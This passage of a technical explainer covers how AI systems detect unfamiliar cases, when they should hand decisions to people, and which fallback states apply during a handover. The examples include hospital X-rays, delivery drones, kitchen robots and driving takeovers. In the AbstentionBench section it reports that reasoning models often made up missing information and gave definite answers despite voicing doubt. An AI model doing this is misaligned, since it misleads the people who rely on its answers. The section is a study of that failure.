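The hospital might set aside 99 X-rays with known diagnoses that it did not use in training. For each one, it calculates an error score of 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct diagnosis. To get sets that include the correct diagnosis at least 90 per cent of the time, it sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. In general, for n cases and a permitted error rate α, it takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

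If that score is 0.80, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. If the network gives pneumonia 0.55, heart failure 0.35 and healthy 0.10, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. The hospital could leave the decision to the system when a set contains one diagnosis and call a doctor when it contains more.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 others, the new error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the probabilities are not calibrated, although a bad network produces larger sets.

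The argument works only if the new patient resembles the old ones. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. An epidemic or a new X-ray machine breaks this assumption. The guarantee can't help with the collapsed lung either, because it isn't one of the three diagnoses from which the sets are drawn.

The 90 per cent rate is also an average over all patients. The sets may contain the right answer for nearly all healthy patients but far less often for those with heart failure. *Mondrian* conformal prediction reduces this problem by calibrating each group separately, if each has enough cases. The rate also does not apply to the cases that the system decides alone, which are those where the set has one member. If 70 of 100 sets have one member and all ten wrong sets are among them, the system is wrong in about 14 per cent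 of the 70.

### How well the scores detect unfamiliar cases

In most tests, researchers train a model on one dataset, mix new cases from it with cases from elsewhere, and check which ones get higher uncertainty scores. They usually summarise the result as the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines this more plainly as the probability that an unfamiliar case scores higher than a familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and a perfect ranking gives 100 per cent.

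On everyday photographs, predicted probability separates unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones fairly well. *AOE* (2026) reports an AUROC of 88 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, when the two kinds resembled each other. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figure was 80 per cent.

Predicted probability did little better than guessing on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgery videos and brain scans. On unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, predicted probability averaged 53 per cent and Mahalanobis distance 79 per cent. Even 79 per cent may overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because the researchers tuned all their detectors on other images from the same unfamiliar datasets. A hospital facing a new disease would have no such images.

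One detector averaged 96 per cent by combining distances from several layers of the network. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading because the detector responds strongly to differences in equipment. It separated tissue slides almost perfectly when the scanner, species and cell type all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type changed.

A similar confusion affects models that work with tables of records. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, point out that researchers usually split records at random, so the same patient or customer may appear in both the training data and the test. In use, most people are new to the model. Wu and colleagues kept the unknown-class records the same and replaced only the familiar records, using ones that belonged to known classes but came from new people or other new groups. The scores fell:

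| Test | AUROC of predicted probability (%) | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (Gutbrod and colleagues) | 56 | 63 |
| Surgery videos (Gutbrod and colleagues) | 50 | 76 |
| Brain scans (Gutbrod and colleagues) | 54 | 96 |
| 14 tables, random split (Wu and colleagues) | 68 | 86 |
| The same tables, new groups (Wu and colleagues) | 57 | 74 |

On a table of gesture data, the model's median confidence was 98 per cent for known classes in familiar groups, 51 per cent for known classes in new groups, and 76 per cent for a class absent from its training data. A system that handed over to a person when confidence was low would therefore have done so more readily for known classes in a new group than for an unknown class.

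Wu and colleagues propose holding whole groups out of the data and recording how the model scores them. This shows what an ordinary new group looks like, so the detector can allow for it. Their method, which combines distances with predicted probability, reached an AUROC of 82 per cent, against 75 for the best existing detector. At a threshold that catches 95 per cent of unknown classes, its false-alarm rate was still about 50 per cent. They designed both the benchmark and the winning method, so an independent test would be useful.

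Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent advantage from combining the two kinds of score on photographs. The results do not necessarily conflict. Holding out groups can correct a score that is too sensitive to new people, but if the network's features contain nothing that separates dogs from cats, no combination of scores can tell them apart.

Training the network on examples of "anything else" is a more direct remedy, but how well it works depends on the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice. Larger models also help, though improvement with size is slow. The largest model they tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of at least 5 per cent on the hardest photographs, however they scored its features.

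### From a ranking to a working threshold

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that AUROC covers every possible threshold, while a detector in use has only one. Li and colleagues tested 14 models at a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar photographs. On average, the scores based on the models' outputs missed more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, did a similar conversion for surveillance video. He built deliberately simple detectors from the normal footage in one dataset and measured how far each new frame lay from it. The AUROC averaged 70 per cent on footage from the same dataset and 50 per cent on footage from the others. At a threshold that caught 90 per cent of abnormal frames, the detectors raised a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour. This somewhat exaggerates the burden because every flagged frame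 counts as an alarm, so at ten frames a second a ten-second false alarm counts 100 times. But an hour has only 36,000 frames, so the median still amounts to flagging nearly 90 per cent of them.

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers write the requirement for a detector as two numbers, such as a false-alarm rate of no more than 2 per cent and a detection rate of at least 90 per cent for unfamiliar cases. Developers cannot test a detector against a requirement that it be "robust".

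### When a handover is worth its cost

The right threshold depends on the consequences of each choice. Chow published the basic rule in 1957 and developed it in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining to answer, the model should decline when its probability of error exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The model answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80 per cent, answers "no" when it is below 20 per cent, and declines in between.

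In Chow's rule the cost of declining is simply given. For a break-glass override, it has to include the delay and the chance that the person gets it wrong. Let C be the cost of a wrong decision, d the cost of the delay, p the probability that the model is wrong and q the probability that the person is wrong. The expected costs are:

system decides alone: pC

system hands over: d + qC

Handing over is cheaper when pC > d + qC. Dividing by C gives the rule:

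p > q + d/C

If the person never makes mistakes, q is zero and this is Chow's rule with c = d/C.

Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of C = 100, the delay from handing over adds a loss of d = 4, and doctors err q = 6 per cent of the time. The model should then hand over a case when its own probability of error, p, is above 0.06 + 4/100 = 10 per cent. If a crisis overloads the doctors, so that the loss from delay rises to 20 and their error rate to 15 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.15 + 20/100 = 35 per cent. For an X-ray with p = 20 per cent, an automated decision has an expected loss of 20 in both situations. Handing over has an expected loss of 10 on a normal day and 35 in the crisis, so the X-ray should go to a doctor only on the normal day.

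Asking for less help in an emergency is sometimes wrong. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that a system should escalate more readily as the stakes rise, and that a threshold nobody can adjust is a design fault. If the crisis also raises the cost of a mistake to 400, the threshold for handing over falls from 35 to 20 per cent. It can't fall below 15 per cent, however high the stakes, because there is no point in giving a doctor a case that the model is less likely than the doctor to get wrong.

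A threshold of 35 per cent is also a sign that both options are poor. The hospital may have a better third option, such as isolating every patient whose case is uncertain until a doctor is free.

If a patient's estimated risk of error moves between 9 and 11 per cent as new readings arrive, a system with a fixed threshold of 10 per cent would repeatedly hand the case over and take it back. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, discuss this kind of instability and suggest *hysteresis*, using two thresholds instead of one. The system might hand the case over at 10 per cent and become eligible to take it back only when the risk falls below 7 per cent.

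A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows p exactly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. If the network gives the collapsed lung a 94 per cent probability of pneumonia, p is estimated at 6 per cent and the model keeps the case. The arithmetic is correct, but the diagnosis is wrong, so the true probability of error is 100 per cent.

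One reason to keep the detector separate from the model is that it can catch errors the model's confidence does not reveal. *Removable Defects* cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues that, for a model of limited flexibility, a threshold on the model's own confidence is not the best way to choose which cases to reject. A separate detector takes extra computing, and developers have to test it as well.

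### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only some cases. Developers judge the model by its *coverage* (the share of cases it answers) and its error rate on those cases.

Suppose the X-ray network would make 60 errors if it answered all 1,000 cases, and 44 of those errors would be in the 200 cases with the lowest probabilities. If it handed over those 200, it would make 16 errors in the other 800, and its error rate would fall from 6 to 2 per cent. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's finding that the slope of this trade-off between errors and handovers equals the rejection threshold. At a threshold of 10 per cent, for example, handing over ten more borderline cases would prevent about one error by the model.

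A hospital could instead fix the number of cases it hands over. *Abstaining Classification* describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises errors, weighted by their seriousness, while keeping the share of cases handed over below a set limit. If doctors can review 200 X-rays a day, they get the 200 most doubtful ones. On a day with 500 doubtful cases, however, the system decides 300 of them alone.

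Selective prediction is based only on how likely the model is to be wrong, but the doctor may struggle with the same cases, such as blurred images. *Learning to defer* also estimates how likely the person is to be wrong about each case. The rule for a case x becomes p(x) > q(x) + d(x)/C.

For a blurred X-ray, the network's chance of error might be 20 per cent and the doctor's 25. With d/C at 4 per cent, the threshold is 29 per cent, so the system should keep the case. For another patient, the network's chance of error might be 9 per cent and the doctor's only 2, because the notes mention a recent injury that the network cannot take into account. The threshold is then 6 per cent, so the doctor should decide. A fixed threshold of 10 per cent would wrongly hand over the first case and keep the second.

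To estimate q(x), developers need past cases for which they know both the doctor's answer and the true diagnosis. Such records are often scarce, and they may come mainly from patients whose doctors thought them worth following up. They also reflect past working conditions. If the hospital brings in retired staff during an epidemic, or the same doctors work twice as many hours, the system may keep sending doctors the kinds of cases that doctors decided well in the past. The developers can update d and C by hand, but they need new data to update q(x).

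### When unfamiliar cases are rare

Suppose the hospital group makes 10,000 automated decisions a day, and 20 of them involve unfamiliar cases. A detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Doctors therefore receive 18 unfamiliar cases and about 200 ordinary ones (2 per cent of 9,980), so about 8 per cent of the cases they receive are unfamiliar.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are real, called *precision*, is:

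precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, T is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. For half of the hospital's alerts to be real, F would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.18 per cent. AUROC does not reflect this, because it compares one unfamiliar case with one familiar case, regardless of how many of each there are. *What Information Matters?* (2026) therefore warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when unfamiliar cases are rare.

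Which detector is better can depend on how rare its target is. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares ways of detecting AI-generated images. If 1 per cent of images are AI-generated, 57 per cent of the alerts from a single detector called AIDE-ProGAN would be correct, compared with 13 per cent of those from an ensemble, which had a false-alarm rate more than nine times as high.

The rarity of unfamiliar cases also affects the handover rule. Suppose the model gets 60 per cent of the truly unfamiliar cases wrong and 3 per cent of the others. It would then make about 17 errors among the 218 flagged cases, or 7.7 per cent. That is below the normal handover threshold of 10 per cent, so sending all of them to doctors would be worse than leaving them with the model. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent of ordinary cases, there would be 68 alerts, and the model would get 18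 per cent of them wrong, which is enough to justify handing them over.

This result depends on every mistake costing the same. If a mistake on an unfamiliar case costs 300 instead of 100, handing over the 218 cases costs less even with the original detector: about 2,400, compared with about 3,800 for leaving them with the model.

In a crisis, unfamiliar cases may stop being rare. If there are 500 a day, the same detector flags 450 of them along with 190 ordinary cases, so 70 per cent of its alerts are real. That is a much larger share than before, but there are three times as many alerts, and the detector now misses 50 unfamiliar cases a day instead of two.

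## Automated reasoning between the model and the human

The hospital group's detector sends doctors 218 cases a day, of which only 18 are unfamiliar. A reasoning layer between the detector and the doctors could examine these cases first. Suppose it clears 90 per cent of the ordinary cases and wrongly clears 10 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Doctors would then receive about 36 cases a day, nearly half of them unfamiliar, but the system would miss about four unfamiliar cases a day instead of two.

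The detector checks every case, so it must be fast and use little computing power. The reasoning layer runs only on cases the detector flags, so it can take longer and use more information. It can let the system continue, choose a fallback that engineers have prepared, collect more data or call a person.

### A drone that slows down to wait for an answer

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a two-stage system for robots such as delivery drones. A drone's ordinary controller works with position and speed, so it could land the drone on a burning roof without detecting the fire.

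In the version that flew, an object detector turns the camera image into a short text description. A small language model converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software compares this embedding with those from earlier, uneventful flights and raises an alarm if none of them is similar. Detecting the objects and computing the embedding take about 0.05 seconds.

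After an alarm, a larger language model receives the description and a list of fallbacks. The drone's task was to land on a red box, and its fallbacks were to land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. The model could choose either fallback or tell the drone to continue. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, ran on a remote server and took an average of 3.1 seconds to reply in 500 trial queries. The researchers allowed 4.3 seconds, enough for 95 per cent of replies.

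While it waits for an answer, a moving drone could move out of reach of a fallback. The controller therefore plans a route to each fallback and makes all the routes identical for the first 4.3 seconds. The drone follows this shared part while it waits, which usually means slowing down. When the answer arrives, the drone can still reach every fallback on the list. A late answer would break this guarantee, but none came late during the researchers' flights.

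In 500 simulated flights, AESOP always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that kept fallback routes ready but ignored the delay managed it 23 per cent of the time, and one that looked for a route only afterwards managed 15 per cent. These figures do not show whether the language model chose well. Sinha and colleagues tested its judgement separately, on written scenarios about an air taxi:

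| Language model, reasoning step by step | Correct decisions (%) | Hazards missed (%) | Average reply time on the drone (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77 | 18 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 11 | 18.9 |

The drone's controller planned only 10 seconds ahead, so the better model would have been too slow for it. In the real flights, the drone diverted when another drone occupied the red box, went to the holding zone when both boxes were occupied, and carried on when the only unexpected object was a keyboard on the ground. The flights show that the design can work, but they covered too few scenarios to estimate how often it would fail.

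### Reasoning before the alarm

A year later, some of the same researchers moved the slow reasoning ahead of the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system in which language models look for landing places and list possible dangers, such as people or high temperatures, during normal flight. On the drone's hardware, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds, and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, the drone took 0.011 seconds to check a place against the stored dangers and about 1.3 seconds to plan a route.

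The stored checks could also be more accurate than a language model questioned on the spot. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version scored 90 per cent, averaging its accuracy on safe and dangerous scenes, while the best reasoning model scored 87. But the score depended heavily on the embedding model. Two other embedding models scored 73 and 66 per cent on the same data, and the one that scored 90 scored 72 on boating scenes. Developers would have to test embedding models again for each kind of robot.

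Much of the 2026 work is on faster detectors. *RC-NF* (2026) uses a statistical model of how the robot and nearby objects normally move, because language models that interpret images can take several seconds. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that takes about 0.2 seconds per check and starts recovery routines that engineers wrote in advance. In 40 real packing runs, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 without help. The monitor never started a recovery unnecessarily, but with only 40 runs, the true rate of unnecessary recoveries could be as high as 7 per cent.

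Language models are still useful where a delay of a few seconds does not matter. In a factory system described in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a language model compares the current image with a normal one and reports any foreign object or incorrectly oriented motor. Alarms trigger either automatic recovery or a request for an operator. Workers also inspect the line every 12 to 15 minutes.

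### Robots that ask for help

AESOP never calls a person, but *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each a probability, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones, using a cut-off calibrated on 400 example scenarios. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

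A kitchen robot with a target of 85 per cent correct plans had the right plan in 87 per cent of trials, compared with 62 per cent without help. It asked for help in 67 per cent of trials. It completed the task in only 76 per cent, because the guarantee covers the plan, not its execution. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, without running the robot, the plans still met the target, but requests for help rose to 86 per cent of trials.

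Later researchers have tried to reduce these requests. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes over-asking to poorly calibrated scores, which leave too many options in the set. Its method first estimates what the person wants and then which actions would achieve it, which lowered the rate of help requests. *INSIGHT* (2025) deals with models that produce a robot's movements directly. Its method learns how uncertainty changes over a sequence of outputs, and the paper reports that conformal prediction was useful mainly as a baseline.

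Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold by counting failed tasks. Suppose the operator accepts a 20 per cent failure rate, and developers try ten thresholds on 100 tasks each. They want at most a 5 per cent chance of approving any threshold with a true failure rate above 20 per cent, which allows 0.5 per cent for each of the ten. If the true rate were 20 per cent, the chance of nine or fewer failures would be 0.23 per cent and the chance of ten or fewer would be 0.57 per cent, so a threshold passes with nine failures but not with ten. The developers then choose the passing threshold that led to the fewest requests.

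In simulation, this method raised one model's average success rate from 63 to 72 per cent, with the robot asking for help at 49 per cent of decision points. Asking equally often at random moments gave a success rate of 65.5 per cent, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right moments. On long tasks, the robot asked at 66 per cent of decision points and succeeded only 43 per cent of the time. The "expert" who answered was another trained program, and a person might not keep up with a robot that needs help with half its decisions.

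Liu and colleagues also stored the expert's corrections for the robot to use later, and requests became less frequent over successive rounds. Each stored correction changes the robot's behaviour, so the old threshold may no longer be safe, and the developers have to recalibrate it on new tasks.

### Rules, physics and language models

A reasoning layer does not have to use a language model. The main alternatives are written rules and calculations based on physics:

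| Type of layer | Speed | Coverage | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Usually almost immediate | Situations the authors foresaw | Read each rule and test it |
| Physics | 0.02 seconds for AESOP's route planner | Anything that breaks a physical law or limit in the model | Prove some properties, then check the model against reality |
| Language model | 3 to 19 seconds on AESOP's drone in 2024 | Many unforeseen situations, if the input describes them | Test it on many cases, since its explanation may be wrong |

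The language-model times are for models that developers have since replaced, but speed still limits what this kind of layer can do. *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) puts the time before a robot collision at about 0.2 seconds and a person's reaction time at about 0.5 seconds. Neither a person nor a language model that takes several seconds could prevent such a collision, so the robot has to respond immediately and automatically.

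Designers can combine the three. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends formal rules for predictable hazards and monitoring during operation for failures the rules miss. In AESOP, the language model interprets a burning roof, while the physics-based planner makes sure the drone can reach the alternative.

The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services plan to evaluate a similar combination for power grid operators, according to the science news site AZoM. The approach, called *neuro-symbolic* AI, combines pattern recognition with explicit knowledge, in this case of how electricity flows. PNNL intends to test the tools on different scenarios in its operations centre. Possible uses include deciding where to shut off power during wildfires and keeping it flowing during a hurricane.

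These are plans, and AZoM gives no test results. Physics-based state estimators already run in control rooms. AZoM reports that data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds. A language model that takes seconds to respond would be more useful for a wildfire shutoff, which operators can plan in advance, than for these sudden changes in demand.

### The same missing data

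The main objection to a reasoning layer is that it works from the same incomplete data as the first component and may invent an explanation for the gap. For example, the readings from the junction's three meters could not show which meter was wrong. A language model could still write a convincing account of a fault in the incoming meter, and more reasoning about the same readings would not show whether that account was true.

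Ren and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object. If the camera software misses the metal bowl, the text mentions only one bowl, and the robot has no reason to ask which one to use.

Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of bad descriptions in simulated driving, where the system had to recognise traps such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The object detector often described real stop signs as pictures too. The best embedding-based detector was right 70 per cent of the time with these descriptions and 94 per cent with corrected ones. GPT-4V, a language model that was given the images themselves, was right 90 per cent of the time. The experiment tested only the first stage, but AESOP's second stage uses the same kind of description, so mistakes in the description would affect it too.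 Giving the second stage the original image would avoid some of them.

A reasoning layer can also help by fetching new data. On the night of the outbreak agency's network fault, a language model given only the low count and the date might attribute the low count to a public holiday and classify the night as normal. If it could check the network, it would find that 20 connections had failed at the same moment.

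If no more data are available, the layer should report that it cannot decide. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this, using 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One was how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The researchers made others by deleting necessary information from mathematics and science problems. A model passed if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

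Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical set called MediQ. Larger versions of the same model did hardly better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two models trained for step-by-step reasoning declined to answer 24 per cent less often, on average, than versions without that training. The reasoning models frequently made up the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Longer reasoning generally made this worse. A carefully written instruction improved the results but did not solve the problem.

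This is a serious weakness in a component meant to examine cases with missing data. However, the models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best available. AbstentionBench scores for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains.

There are some signs that training can make reasoning models better at declining questions they can't answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models often recognise internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. If that is right, developers need to change what the models do with information they already have. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) states its main finding in its title. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model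 that learns to answer "I don't know". Each prompt includes a sentence giving the reward for declining, which an operator could in principle use to make the model more cautious.

Until better evidence is available, a fixed rule can limit the damage. The outbreak agency could let a language model investigate missing reports but forbid it to clear any night when fewer than 32 laboratories reported. The model could then help the epidemiologist without being able to cancel the trigger.

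### When a second layer saves work

How much work a reasoning layer saves depends on how many of the alerts are false. The hospital's figures change considerably on a crisis day with 500 unfamiliar cases, even if the layer is exactly as accurate as before:

| | Ordinary day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cases | 20 | 500 |
| Cases sent to doctors without the layer | 218 | 640 |
| Cases sent to doctors with the layer | 36 | 424 |
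| Unfamiliar cases missed without the layer | 2 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar cases missed with the layer | 4 | 95 |

On an ordinary day, the layer removes more than 80 per cent of the doctors' extra work and misses two more cases. On the crisis day, it removes only a third of the extra work and misses 45 more cases. A manager who counted only the requests would see an improvement on both days.

The layer also takes time. If a patient needs a decision within 30 seconds and the language model takes 19, a doctor paged afterwards has 11 seconds left. The hospital could page the doctor as soon as the detector fires and run the language model at the same time. That would protect the doctor's time to decide, but it would not reduce the number of pages.

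*RESCUE* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate a monitor together with the actions its alarms trigger. A reasoning layer that correctly recommends isolating a patient achieves little if the isolation ward is full. The relevant comparison for the hospital is between patient outcomes with and without the layer.

The crisis figures are based on the layer wrongly clearing one unfamiliar case in ten. In an epidemic, most of the unfamiliar patients may have the same new disease, and the layer could make the same mistake about all 450 that the detector had correctly flagged. Doctors would then receive only 19 cases, all of them ordinary. The hospital could guard against this by sending doctors ten randomly chosen cleared cases every day. The sample would usually contain no unfamiliar cases on an ordinary day, but in this epidemic about seven of the ten patients would have the new disease.

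## What the system does while a person takes over

While the outbreak agency's epidemiologist logs in, hospitals keep following the previous day's alert level. A well-planned fallback state gives the person more time, but a poor or unplanned one can cause harm before anyone makes a decision.

### Choosing a fallback state

Designers have four main options, which they can combine:

| Fallback state | Example | What can go wrong |
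|---|---|---|
| Stop | A hospital's robotic supply cart brakes | The cart blocks a corridor |
| Hold the last safe setting | The outbreak agency keeps yesterday's alert level | The setting goes out of date |
| Switch to a simpler controller | An insulin pump changes from calculated doses to a fixed one | The simpler controller can't respond to a meal |
| Continue with reduced authority | A hospital's model may raise alarms but no longer cancel them | Staff don't realise which tasks are now theirs |

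Stopping is safe if the machine harms nobody at rest and nobody depends on its work. A factory robot often meets both conditions. A power grid meets neither, because supply has to match demand at every moment, and switching off a region as a precaution causes the blackout operators are trying to prevent. A ventilator that stops when a sensor fails may kill the patient. Stopping may protect a driverless car's passengers, but the stalled car can delay an ambulance.

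The right choice can also depend on how long the handover lasts. If an insulin pump loses its glucose sensor, stopping the insulin removes the immediate danger of an overdose, but a patient whose body makes no insulin could become seriously ill within hours. A low fixed dose may be better overnight.

Holding a setting has a similar time limit. If infections double every three days, they will be 26 per cent higher after one day and five times as high after a week. Keeping yesterday's alert level might be acceptable for one night, but the agency should decide in advance when it will expire and what will replace it.

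### The simplex architecture

Engineers have a well-developed method for switching to a simpler controller, called the *simplex architecture*. A complex controller runs the machine until a monitor detects danger, and then a simple controller takes over. Engineers verify the simple controller in advance by showing that it keeps the machine within safe limits.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the idea to testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and updating control software during operation. Neither use requires machine learning, but engineers have since used neural networks as the complex controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

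*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't have to do the complex controller's job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an extreme example, Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a single manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

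The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the supply cart travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds. The cart needs 2 metres to stop and can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so it needs to switch while the obstacle is at least 2.2 metres away.

However, the monitor has to allow for what the complex controller could do before the next check. If the controller accelerated the cart at 1 metre per second squared, the cart would cover 0.205 metres in that time and reach 2.1 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes another 2.205 metres. The monitor should therefore switch whenever a stationary obstacle is less than 0.205 + 2.205 = 2.41 metres away.

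Moving obstacles require more calculation. The method in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* calculates the *reachable set*, which contains every position a vehicle could reach within a short period. If this set overlaps with an obstacle or with another vehicle's reachable set, the safety controller takes over. A monitor designed to allow for anyone in the corridor stepping in front of the cart would over-trigger, making the cart brake for nearly everyone and travel slowly.

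Some good controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification. For example, the cart's software could calculate a complete braking plan at each check and let the complex controller continue only if the plan ended safely. Otherwise, it would carry out the last plan that had passed. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

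In the traditional design, the simple controller then stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to switch back to the neural network and retrain it during operation. They tried the design on an artificial pancreas and a ground rover. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also lets the complex controller resume once the machine is safe and stable.

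Simplex has an important weakness as a break-glass fallback, because its monitor also needs data. If the cart's distance sensor fails, the monitor can't distinguish an obstacle 2 metres away from one 20 metres away. It should treat the missing reading as a danger and brake, since braking doesn't require a distance reading. A simple controller that steered around obstacles wouldn't work here, even if engineers had verified it thoroughly, because it would need the same sensor.

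The method also requires a definition of danger that a monitor can check. Engineers can write one for a collision, but a wrong diagnosis or a false all-clear is much harder to define. In those cases, holding a setting or reducing the system's authority is usually more practical.

### The handover time budget

A handover has five stages: the system detects the problem, notifies a person, and waits while that person understands the situation, decides and acts. It succeeds only if:

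detection + notification + understanding + decision + action < time before harm

Suppose the outbreak agency's network connections fail at 11 p.m. and the system detects the fault 120 minutes later, when it counts the reports at 1 a.m. The epidemiologist then takes 25 minutes to accept the decision, 30 to phone the laboratories and 5 to issue the alert. She finishes at 2 a.m., 180 minutes after the connections failed. If hospitals assign isolation beds at 7 a.m., the alert reaches them five hours before then.

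The agency could save the most time by detecting the fault sooner. If each connection sent a signal every 10 minutes, the system would detect the fault within about 10 minutes and the total time would fall to 70 minutes, which is a larger saving than the epidemiologist could make by reading faster.

The time before harm should end at the last moment when the person's action would still work. In a driving-simulator experiment at TU Delft, described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the car requested a takeover when it was 7 seconds from a collision scene ahead. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), that would be 210 metres. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 56 metres, so the driver would have to start braking within 5.1 seconds to stop in time.

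A fallback state can give the driver more time. If the car starts braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, when it requests a takeover, the driver can wait 10.5 seconds before braking hard. This assumes that the car can still brake despite the fault and that traffic behind can slow down too.

### How long drivers take

The largest set of measurements is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from a takeover request or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It therefore excluded the time the car needed to detect the problem and did not show whether the driver did the right thing.

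Average takeover times in this literature range from 0.87 seconds, for drivers braking at a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, for drivers given a 60-second countdown. The slower group may have been just as capable, since drivers tend to use the time they have. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so.

An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, also found that drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. The mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds, 3.04 seconds when they had 7, and 2.96 seconds across all conditions. These averages do not show that 3 seconds is enough. Other reviewers judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds adequate, and longer budgets went with slower but better takeovers.

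Averages also hide the slow drivers who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 12 per cent of drivers would then miss the 5.1-second limit. If the car braked gently while it waited, the limit would be 10.5 seconds and fewer than 1 per cent would miss it. In this example, a better fallback prevents more missed limits than a modest improvement in the average response time could.

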